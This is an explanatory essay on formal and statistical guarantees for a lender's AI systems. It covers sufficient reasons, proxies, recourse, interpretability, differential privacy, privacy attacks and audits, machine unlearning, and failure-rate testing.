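Finding sufficient reasons can take a great deal of computation. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how much computation several questions require for models with yes/no features.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear rules | ReLU networks |
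|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the fewest features one must change to flip the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| How many people with these features does the model approve? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are roughly as hard as verification. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem probably remains hard even for a program that can call a perfect verifier, because the program may need exponentially many calls. The table mostly supports the common view that trees and linear rules are easier to interpret than networks, but finding the smallest reason is hard even for a tree, which people often regard as the easiest model to read. Barceló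 and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability.

A lender can settle for a reason that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed from it. To find one, a program starts with all the applicant's features, tries to free each in turn so that it can take any value, and uses a verifier to check whether the decision still holds. This takes one query per feature, but the result depends on the order. Suppose an approved applicant clears the cut-off by 6 points, and the worst values of her four features would lower her score by 1, 2, 3 and 5 points. If the program frees the 5-point feature first, it can then free only the 1-point feature, so it reports the other two as the reason. If it starts with the smallest losses, it can free three features and report only the 5-point one.

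The arithmetic works because the losses add up, as they do in a neural additive model, which sums the outputs of a small network for each feature. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) sorts the features by their worst losses to find the smallest sufficient reason with few further queries. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem becomes as hard as for ordinary networks once features can interact, even in groups of limited size, but is manageable if the interacting features fall into small groups that do not overlap. On HELOC, a public data set on home-equity credit, the second paper's method found reasons containing 21% of the features on average and took about 12 minutes for each, compared with 55% and about 50 minutes when features were freed in a fixed order.

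Those reasons hold only while the remaining features stay within a distance of 0.1 from the applicant's own values, so a notice could not truthfully say that they hold whatever the rest of the applicant's file contains. Other ways of weakening the guarantee can make reasons harder to find. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), finding the smallest reason for a network is NP-complete if the other features take one set of default values. If the decision has to hold only with a stated probability, the problem is NP^PP-hard, which is probably harder than when no exceptions are allowed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that allowing exceptions makes even minimal reasons NP-hard to find for decision trees, where they are otherwise quick to compute. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022)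 notes that reasons may be too long for people to take in.

### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that the difficulty goes deeper than computing cost. He measures the complexity K(f) of a model f by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If an explanation g is simpler than f by more than a fixed constant, then

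g(x) ≠ f(x), for at least one x.

The proof is that if g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g. Rao draws a trilemma for regulators from this, in which they cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. He suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may contain such a contradiction.

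The theorem is correct but guarantees only one disagreement, which might concern a combination of features that no applicant will ever have. A stronger result in the same paper, about how often an explanation fails, would be more useful but is false as stated. It is that, for a random yes/no function of n yes/no features, every explanation even slightly more than n bits shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. With 20 features the table has 1,048,576 answers, and a program that stores all but the last few hundred is short enough, yet wrong on at most those few hundred. The printed proof does work for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table, which includes anything a person could read. But a lender's network is nothing like a random function, which could not predict repayment.

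Rao also defines an explanation as a complete substitute for the model, with an answer for every input. A sufficient reason covers only some inputs. For example, "This lender refuses everyone with a past default" can be true without exception and still be much shorter than most networks, because it leaves out all other applicants. Article 86 requires the main elements of one decision, and Article 13 requires that deployers can interpret outputs and use them appropriately. Neither article calls for a short formula that reproduces the whole network, so the theorem does not show that either requirement is impossible to meet. The theorem does count against a vendor who presents a simple formula as equivalent to its network. Such a vendor should state how often the two differ, and for which applicants.

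### Protected characteristics and proxies

Even if the lender deletes the field for sex, the network may treat women and men differently through other fields. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this criterion counts against them without mentioning their background.

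In statistical terms, a feature Z is a proxy for a characteristic G if knowing Z changes the probability of G. To measure how strong a proxy is, let someone guess each person's group from Z in the best possible way, and let b be the average of the shares guessed correctly in the two groups. Then every decision rule that uses only Z satisfies

|Pr[approve, given G = 1] − Pr[approve, given G = 0]| ≤ 2b − 1.

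The bound holds because a decision can serve as a guess about which group a person belongs to. Guessing "group 1" for everyone approved and "group 2" for everyone refused gives an average accuracy of one half plus half the gap in approval rates, and no guess can beat b. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another live in the north of a city, so that b is 0.8. The gap then cannot exceed 60 percentage points, which is the gap a lender produces by approving the north and refusing the south. The bound applies to every network trained on the same features, so it still holds after retraining as long as the population stays the same. With dozens of fields, however, b is probably high and the bound weak. A poor guesser does not prove that b is low, because a better one might exist.

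This definition includes too much, since income and occupation are associated with sex to some degree. Anupam Datta and colleagues proposed a narrower one in 2017, which counts a quantity inside a model as a proxy in use only if it is strongly associated with the characteristic and influences the output.

A causal definition asks where the association comes from. Z is then a proxy if G is one of its causes, and the quantity of interest is the difference between

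Pr[approve, do(G = 1)] and Pr[approve, do(G = 0)],

where "do" means setting the characteristic from outside and letting the consequences follow. Landlords in the north might turn away members of a religion, so that religion affects where people live. Alternatively, the village a family came from might explain both its religion and its district. The lender's data could look the same in either case, so no amount of it can decide between them.

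The lender can apply the statistical definition only with data that record the characteristic. Regulation B generally bars American creditors from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans. The causal definition requires a causal diagram, defended with evidence from outside the lender's files. Examining the network alone therefore cannot prove, as Pinch demands, that a system uses no protected characteristic even by proxy, but a lender with the right data can bound the gap in approvals.

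### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby x′ with the opposite decision, but for recourse the applicant must also be able to get from x to x′. Write M(x) for the set of files she could reach by her own actions or by waiting. Recourse exists if

d(x′) = approve, for some x′ in M(x).

The table applies the scorecard to three refused applicants. The attributions are Shapley values for the score, relative to a population in which the features are independent and each equals 1 for half of the people.

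| Applicant | Score | Attributions to A, S, D | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account, no savings, no default | 0 | −1.5, −1, +2 | Wait until the account is old |
| Old account, no savings, default | −1 | +1.5, −1, −2 | None |
| Old account, savings, default | 1 | +1.5, +1, −2 | None |

Nobody can undo a past default, and anyone with D = 1 scores at most 1. For the two applicants with a default, the attribution of −2 to it is correct, and so is the counterfactual "without the default, you would have got the loan", but neither gives them a way to get the loan. The second applicant might take the −1 for savings as advice to save. If she did, she would match the third applicant, with a score of 1, and be refused again.

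Marques-Silva and Huang recall the theorem that any set of changes flipping a decision must alter at least one feature in every sufficient reason. So an applicant has no recourse if one sufficient reason consists entirely of facts she cannot change. A single fact can leave a whole group without recourse in this way, as D = 1 does here.

In 2023, Avni Kothari and colleagues introduced a test for this called recourse verification. It either finds an approval in M(x) or proves that M(x) contains none. For a neural network, proving that none exists is a verification problem like those in the previous section, with M(x) as the set of inputs and "refuse" as the required output. If M(x) is small and finite, a program can query the system on every member, without access to the weights.

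The difficult part is describing M(x), which has to reflect rules such as that age only goes up, an account cannot be older than its holder, and a new job resets the years in the current job. If the lender omits such a rule, the test may report recourse that no one can use. A proof that recourse exists also covers only the present network, which the lender may have retrained by the time the applicant has saved enough or waited long enough. A lender may have a defensible reason to refuse everyone under 18, so a proof that no recourse exists is not always an objection to the system, but it does show that a letter suggesting improvements would be misleading.

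Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved in 2022 that no attribution method can always point towards recourse and also give similar people similar attributions for every model. Suppose a network refuses loan terms strictly between 24 and 36 months and approves all others, and applicants can change the term by at most 8 months. The attribution must point down for someone who asked for 25 months, who has to shorten the term, and up for someone who asked for 35 months, who has to lengthen it. If the attribution varies continuously with the term, it is zero at some term between 25 and 35 months. Someone who asked for that term gets no direction, although an approved term is at most 6 months away.

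The lender can still send a useful letter by offering two options, "24 months or less, or 36 months or more". This avoids the contradiction because it is not a single attribution. The conflict need not arise for a score that only rises with income and only falls with debt. The theorem mainly rules out using one number per feature as a universal format for advice.

### Models simple enough to read

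Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations added to a model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, and one that does not match gives some people a wrong account of their decision. She recommends models that people can read directly, such as scorecards and short lists of rules. She also disputes that such models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns, as a lender's files do. She argues in part that many different models often fit such data about equally well, so a simple one is likely to be among them.

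Experiments by Refaeli and colleagues give partial evidence of how much accuracy a readable model loses. They tested two kinds of additive model on nine tabular data sets. One kind let any two features interact, and the other allowed interactions only within small, separate groups of features. The restriction changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points in either direction. The restricted model was more accurate on HELOC, at 74.1% against 72.5%, and both models reached 72.5% on a German credit data set. However, the researchers report that models with interactions were significantly more accurate than purely additive ones. On a bicycle-rental data set, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0% as the largest permitted interaction grew from two features to four. None of these figures compares a readable model with the best unrestricted network. They suggest that a lender might lose little accuracy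 by limiting interactions, and that it should measure the loss on its own data before claiming to need an opaque model.

Readable models still need proofs. People usually interpret additive networks by plotting one curve per feature, and Bassan and colleagues show how such plots can mislead. On HELOC, a reader might conclude from the curves that one feature alone guarantees a positive output, although small changes in two others can flip the output. A curve plotted from sampled points can also miss a sharp dip between them. Even in the three-term scorecard, it isn't obvious that savings never matter, but anyone can establish this by checking eight cases. Experiments with people are needed to show whether readers understand such models better.

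### Mechanisms inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a trained network computes its output by identifying the units and connections that perform a particular function. Such an account would explain a decision more deeply than an attribution does, but several accounts may fit the same network equally well. Suppose two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both output 1 for an old account with no default and 0 otherwise, and the network approves if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1. Either unit alone reproduces every decision, so a researcher looking for the smallest working mechanism can report either one with equal justification. Switching off one unit changes no decision, which might suggest that it plays no part, but switching off both makes the network refuse everyone.

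In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues systematically searched small networks and found that this kind of ambiguity is common. Different parts of a network could reproduce the same behaviour, and one part could support different interpretations. For a lender, "the mechanism behind the refusal" may therefore not be well defined until somebody states what counts as a mechanism and how to choose among candidates. The ambiguity matters less for proving something about the network's behaviour, because any correct account can be used in the proof.

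Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. The network used earlier to explain branch and bound always outputs 0 because it subtracts one unit from an identical copy. If a larger network adds up 30 such differences, each with its own input, a verifier that splits every pair into active and inactive cases could face 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Someone who knows that the units are copies can prove that the output is 0 just by comparing the weights within each of the 30 pairs.

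Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on very small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each giving a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and applied them to networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter guarantees.

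The main obstacle was that trained networks only approximately follow the mechanism a researcher describes. If the outputs of the two units in each of the 30 pairs differ by up to 0.01, a short proof has to assume that all the differences point the same way, so it can guarantee only that the total stays within 0.3. Most of the differences may cancel, but proving that means examining the pairs together, which makes the proof long again. In larger networks these errors accumulate from layer to layer, and nobody has yet shown that the method produces useful guarantees for a network of practical size.

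## Privacy guarantees, data deletion and the attacks that test them

The lender's former customer may want to know what the network reveals about him and may ask the lender to delete his data. Both concerns are about how much the network depends on his record. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability that training produces any particular network.

### What epsilon means

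A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of networks. S can be any collection of possible results, such as all the networks that score this customer above 0.95. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and it does so in both directions because D and D′ can change places. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ratio, and e is about 2.718. If ε and δ were both zero, nobody's record could affect the network, so it would learn nothing.

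For example, suppose a lender asks borrowers whether they have ever missed a payment, and each tells the truth with probability 3/4 and otherwise lies. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has missed a payment as from someone who has not, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. No single answer is strong evidence about the person who gave it, but the lender can still estimate the share p of borrowers who have missed a payment. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 35% answer "yes", the estimate of p is 20%.

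Now suppose an attacker wants to work out whether the customer was in the training data. If δ is zero, seeing the network can multiply the odds that he was by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts from even odds can therefore become at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

certain. One can also look at the attacker's error rates. If an attack wrongly accuses a share a of the people who were not in the data, it can detect at most a share e^ε · a of those who were. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, cover both readings, in order to interpret the protection of the 2020 US census.

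| ε | Greatest certainty, starting from 50% | Greatest certainty, starting from 1% | Most members an attack can detect with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1 the customer can still plausibly deny that he was in the data. At ε = 8 the guarantee by itself gives him almost no protection, although a real attacker may be far less successful than the table allows. The limits hold even against an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power. Practitioners have not agreed on how to choose ε.

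The guarantee covers only the difference his own record makes. If the network shows that people in his occupation often default, that pattern reveals something about him whether or not he was ever a customer.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues published the standard method for training a network privately, which modifies ordinary training. In each step, the program computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch, which measures how changes to the weights would affect the model's error on that record. It clips any gradient longer than a limit C by scaling it down to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, divides by the batch size and updates the weights. An accounting program tracks the total privacy loss.

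Consider a model with one weight and a batch of four loans whose gradients are 0.4, −0.6, 0.5 and 9.0. With C = 1, clipping reduces the last gradient to 1, so the sum is 1.3. Without the last customer, it would be 0.3. Clipping guarantees that no customer can shift the sum by more than 1, and adding noise with a standard deviation of, say, 4 makes it hard to tell 1.3 from 0.3. The amount of noise does not depend on the number of records in the batch, so a batch of 4,000 gives a much clearer signal than a batch of four. Clipping reduces the influence of unusual records the most, so the lender's network may become less accurate for unusual applicants in particular.

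Privacy losses add up over the steps. A crude rule adds the epsilons, so 100 steps at 0.1 each total 10. Gaussian noise allows a more precise rule, under which 100 steps with σ = 20 reveal exactly as much as one step with σ = 2. Selecting records at random for each step also reduces the loss, because the attacker does not know which steps used the customer's record.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained in this way from the beginning. Training took 100,000 steps, each using a batch of about 518,000 text sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The data set had 13 trillion tokens, so the chance of a given sequence being in any one batch was roughly one in 25,000. The noise setting was σ = 0.61, so a sequence could shift the sum by up to 1.6 standard deviations of the noise in a step that used it. A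 shift of that size is quite noticeable, so much of the protection comes from selecting the sequences at random.

The proof therefore depends on how the software draws batches. It requires each sequence to be included independently with a fixed probability, but most training programs shuffle the data and work through the list. The VaultGemma team built a sampler that meets this requirement and then pads or cuts each batch to a constant size. The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

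The loss of accuracy is considerable. Sinha and colleagues compare the model with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an older and slightly larger model.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likely end of a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
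| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma paper concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years ago. Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 overstates how much performance is lost to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the data and the older recipe of Gemma 2. Comparing it with GPT-2 probably understates the loss, since an ordinary model trained today on VaultGemma's data would presumably beat GPT-2 easily.

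*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scores text generated by the models with FactScore, the share of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports. On AI topics, VaultGemma averages 43.2% and Gemma 3 averages 51.9%. On science topics, the averages are 39.5% and 50.4%. The gap is wider for the share of texts with at least half of their claims supported. On science topics, 219 of Gemma 3's 819 texts (27%) met that threshold, compared with 81 of VaultGemma's 778 (10%).

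Facts are hard to learn with private training. The training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail that is equally rare, and the noise tends to hide both. Repayment patterns are easier to learn because thousands of borrowers share them. A lender with plenty of records might therefore lose much less accuracy than VaultGemma did, but it would have to measure the loss on its own data.

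### Whose data the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but a person may appear in many. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in the training data, although for most sources the number was below three, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. A standard bound multiplies ε by the number of copies. Two copies give ε = 4, at which an attacker could go from even odds to 98% confidence that the text was in the training data. Seven copies give ε = 14, which guarantees almost no protection. The real leakage may be much smaller, but the theorem no longer proves it.

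A lender can avoid this problem by treating everything it holds about one customer as a single record. It would also have to extend the privacy guarantee to the steps around training. VaultGemma's guarantee covers its training steps but not its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Google uses the same tokenizer for its other models, and it is not private.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has published guidance to help buyers judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that it will be impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) arranges the factors to check as a pyramid and describes "privacy hazards", common mistakes in turning the mathematics into software. In the picture that NIST published with the 2023 draft, ε is the small block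 at the top of the pyramid and exposure during data collection is the large block at the bottom. That order seems right for the lender, because a low ε for the network does little to protect the customer if staff can copy the loan files.

### Attacks and audits

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a given record was in a network's training data. Networks usually fit their training records slightly better than new ones. If a lender's network gives a customer a 99% chance of repaying, while networks trained without his record give him about 85%, the attacker will guess that his record was in the training data. The guess can do harm when membership is itself secret, for example if the network was trained only on people who defaulted. To work out how often such guesses are wrong, the attacker needs to know how networks trained without the record behave. The lender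 can train such networks, but the customer usually cannot, so he will struggle to prove that the lender used his record.

Extraction attacks recover the training data itself, and are mainly a danger with models that write text. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as a match if it was identical or differed by at most 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some of their training text in this test, and VaultGemma reproduced none. With zero matches in a million random samples, the true rate for this kind of prompt is very probably below three in a million. An attacker with better prompts, or one who retrains the model first, might still extract something.

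A privacy audit uses attacks to put a number on leakage. Suppose the lender invents 1,000 customers and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to include the record in training. An auditor who has not seen the tosses then examines the network and names 100 records that she thinks went in. If ε were 1 and δ zero, she could expect to be right at most 73% of the time. If she is right about 90 of the 100, then

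ε ≥ ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2,

or about 1.6 after an allowance for lucky guesses. A lender that had claimed ε = 1 would have to look for a bug or a mistake in its proof. A lender that had claimed ε = 8 would pass, and all anyone would know is that the true figure lies between 1.6 and 8.

An attack therefore gives a lower bound on leakage and a proof gives an upper bound. For VaultGemma, the proof gives an upper bound of ε = 2, while an extraction test that finds nothing gives no lower bound above zero, so any value from 0 to 2 is consistent with the evidence. Part of such a gap comes from the proof's assumptions about the attacker. The usual accounting assumes the attacker sees the weights after every training step, whereas a real attacker sees only the final network or its answers. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2021 that when an attacker had all the powers the proof assumes, including a free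 choice of data set, the lower bound matched the upper bound. With realistic restrictions, the attacks were much weaker. The proof is therefore about as tight as its assumptions allow, and getting a smaller ε for the same training requires a proof about weaker attackers.

### When a model counts as anonymous

If a network's weights contain personal data, the GDPR applies to the network as well as to the loan files. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that information may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form. Developers are wary of such language, and the VaultGemma report stresses in a footnote that memorisation does not mean that the model contains a copy of its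 training data.

Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The test takes into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the model's operator or anyone else. These means depend on cost, time, available technology and who has access, so an authority may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

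This legal test resembles differential privacy in protecting each person and not merely the average, but it sets no number for "insignificant" and considers only attackers who use reasonable means. Differential privacy assumes no such limit on the attacker. A network with no privacy proof could pass the legal test if it is small, well guarded and resistant to attack. A network with ε = 8 could fail it, because the proof does not rule out a practical way to recover data. A small ε that covers everything about one person would be strong evidence of anonymity, but the EDPB treats differential privacy as one item on a list and says that no item is conclusive.

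The Opinion sensibly treats passing tests against well-known attacks as evidence only of resistance to those attacks. It also puts the burden of proof on the operator. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find that the operator has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The documents should ideally include the ratio of training data to model parameters, who tested the model and how, and the results.

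The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to a model's operation if the operator can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data. Even if the model was trained on personal data unlawfully, that should then not affect its later use.

Under EU law, whether data counts as personal has since come to depend more on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data need not be personal data for every recipient, depending on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if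 somebody else does. The same weights could then count as personal data for the lender, which has the loan files, and fall outside the GDPR for a company that buys the network. The network's privacy guarantee would be the same for both, because differential privacy does not depend on who holds the network.

### Deleting one customer

The surest way to remove the customer's influence is to retrain the model without his record. Developers who plan for deletion can reduce the computation this takes. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, describe SISA, a method that divides the training data into separate groups, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. With ten groups, deleting one customer's record means retraining only one of the ten models.

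Deletion can also expose the person who asked for it. Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker who queries the model before and after a deletion can compare the answers. If the customer's score drops from 0.99 to 0.85 and nobody else's changes much, the attacker can infer whose record the lender removed. An attacker can also plant records in the training data and then request their removal, either to change the model's behaviour or to force the operator into repeated, expensive retraining.

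Certified unlearning avoids full retraining but offers a proof. Let D be the original data, U the records to remove, and R the rest. An unlearning procedure F satisfies the definition if, for every set S of networks,

Pr[F(U, A(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(∅, A(R)) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. On the left, the operator trains on everything and then removes U. On the right, it trains without U and runs the same procedure with nothing to remove. (The full definition also lets F use some statistics about the data.) The formula has the same shape as differential privacy. A network that the lender trained with (ε, δ)-differential privacy therefore already satisfies it for one customer if F does nothing at all.

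Most certified methods need the remaining data. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, replace it with a surrogate data set that resembles the original. They still need the records to be removed. Their method takes one step from the trained weights w to new weights,

w′ = w + [m/(n − m)] · H⁻¹g,

where n is the number of original records, m the number to remove, g the average slope of the error on the removed records, and H the curvature of the error on the rest. It then adds noise.

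Suppose ten loans each have x = 1, and eight borrowers repaid (y = 1) while two did not (y = 0). A model with one weight w, trained with squared error, learns w = 0.8. To remove one borrower who did not repay, we use the gradient of that borrower's loss, g = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the second derivative of the loss, H = 2. The step is (1/9) × 1.6/2 = 0.089, so w′ = 0.889. Retraining on the other nine loans also gives 8/9, or 0.889.

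Without the original data, the operator has to estimate H from the surrogate. If the surrogate's curvature is 2.4, the method's estimate for the remaining nine loans is (10 × 2.4 − 2)/9 = 2.44, and the step ends at 0.873. The operator doesn't know that it missed by 0.016, but the theorem supplies an upper limit Δ on the miss, which grows with the statistical distance between the two data sets. Noise with standard deviation

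σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

then hides the difference. For Δ = 0.02, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 0.19, which would ruin a model with a weight of 0.87. With 10,000 loans, removing one moves the weight about a thousandth as far, so the necessary noise can be far smaller.

### Why the two unlearning results do not conflict

In SOTA Letters, Pinch compares this method with Yu and colleagues' theorem on unlearning after staged training. He argues that the two only seem to contradict each other, because they use different assumptions about the data and different descriptions of unlearning. He is right, and the most important assumption is about how training ended.

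In the earlier model with one weight, stage A teaches it to answer 1 and stage B to answer 0. If the lender trains on both examples together to convergence, w is 0.5 whatever their order. To remove A, the step is ½ × 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.5, which gives w′ = 0, exactly what retraining on B alone would give. The two models trained in stages ended at 0.25 and 0.50. The same formula also takes the model at 0.50 to 0, but it takes the model at 0.25 to −0.5. The formula works only from the weight that minimizes the error on all the data, and a model trained in stages generally ends somewhere else.

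Basaran and colleagues assume that training has reached that lowest point. They also assume that the error is strongly convex, so there is only one such point and the order of training does not affect the final weights. Yu and colleagues study models in which the order does affect them. Their theorem also concerns methods that use only gradients on the forgotten data, while the certified method takes curvature from the surrogate. The theorem requires the predictions to come within a fixed tolerance of a retrained model's, whereas the certificate compares probabilities after noise is added. Both results can be true, and an operator has to find out which set of assumptions fits its network. An ordinary neural network does not meet the certificate's assumptions, because its error is not convex.

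### How unlearned models do in tests

Basaran and colleagues mostly tested linear models on features that an existing image network had extracted from photographs. On three photo collections, they removed a tenth of the data, and their method's accuracy on new images stayed within 1.5 percentage points of retraining. They also ran a membership attack to distinguish removed images from images the model had never seen. It was correct 48.8% to 52.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Against the retrained models, which had not been trained on the removed images, it was correct 48.0% to 52.5% of the time. The attack therefore detected no trace of the removed images. If it is treated as a privacy audit, even 52.6% accuracy would imply an ε of only about 0.1.

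A less reassuring test measures how many training steps a model needs to relearn the removed images, on the theory that a model with traces of them will relearn faster. On one collection of dog photographs, a retrained model needed 70 steps and the unlearned one needed 15. In other settings the two were close, and in some the unlearned model was slower. The measure therefore appears to be noisy, but it does show why one good test result is not enough.

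The certificates in these experiments are approximate because the researchers tuned the constants that describe the shape of the error and, for the photographs, estimated the distance between the data sets. They also applied the method to a simplified neural network in which the output depends linearly on the weights. After they removed a whole class of images, accuracy on that class fell to 5.1%, compared with 4.2% when the method could use the original data. A certificate for the simplified network does not apply to the full one.

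Language models do worse at unlearning. Yu and colleagues cite several recent analyses that found common tests of unlearned language models can be misleading. Their own experiments show that unlearning can also severely damage other abilities. Making one Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters forget how to refuse unsafe requests lowered its accuracy in school mathematics by 55 percentage points.

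### What the lender can tell the customer

Suppose the customer has a right to erasure and asks whether his data is gone. The honest answer depends on what the lender did.

| What the lender did | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Deleted the record and kept the network | "We deleted your record. We still use a network that we trained with it." |
| Retrained without the record | "We trained the network we now use without your record." |
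| Used differential privacy from the start, with ε = 1 per customer and a negligible δ | "Someone who thought it a toss-up whether you were in our data could become at most about 73% sure by studying the network." |
| Used certified unlearning | "Under assumptions that we can show you, the network is statistically close to one that never used your record." |
| Used unlearning without a certificate | "We adjusted the network, and the tests we ran found no trace of your record. Other tests might." |

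If the network counts as anonymous under the EDPB's test, the lender may be able to keep using it after deleting the record. Whichever of these answers applies, the lender has no basis for telling the customer that nothing about him remains, because earlier copies of the network may still be in use elsewhere, and even a retrained network can predict his behaviour from that of similar people.

Pinch demands that an operator show that a system does not use an item of personal data, or else remove it. At least for a lender, this demand is therefore easier to meet than his letter suggests. Retraining a credit network with a few dozen inputs takes little compute, and an auditor can replay the training to confirm that the record was absent. Retraining after every request is not feasible for a language model that took 2,048 chips and trillions of tokens to train. Its developer has to build in the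 privacy guarantee before training starts and, at present, accept a clearly weaker model as a result.

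## Statistical tests of failure rates

A lender can estimate how often its system fails by running cases with known answers through it and counting the errors. The lender does not need to know how the network reaches its scores. If loan officers handle the test cases as they would real ones, the count also includes the officers' mistakes, which a proof about the network cannot cover.

Regulators already accept this kind of evidence where lives depend on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and drug agencies approve new medicines largely on the results of trials in patients. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) gives the example of jet engines, which occasionally fail. Manufacturers estimate the mean time between failures and use it in the safety analysis of the whole engine system. Levy and Perl cite an aviation guideline under which a safety-critical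 function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. On this view, people can rely on a network without first solving Pinch's puzzle about the order of training data.

Tests in other industries rest on a good deal of theory, which limits the comparison with AI. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers know from physics which variables matter. A lender has no similar theory for inferring that a network that scores 3,000 applicants correctly will do well on applicants unlike them. An error count therefore supports claims only about the kind of cases tested.

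### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate p were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests would be about 5%. So if a lender runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, claiming a failure rate below p with this confidence takes about 3/p tests without a failure. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, that means 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

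When failures are more common, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds whatever the true rate is. If p̂ is the share of tests that fail, then

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting t to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives about 18,400 tests for an estimate of the failure rate within one percentage point. When failures are rare, the inequality gives a larger number of tests than necessary, as the last two rows of the table show.

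| Claim | Failures seen | Method | Independent tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | 0 | Direct calculation | 3,000 |
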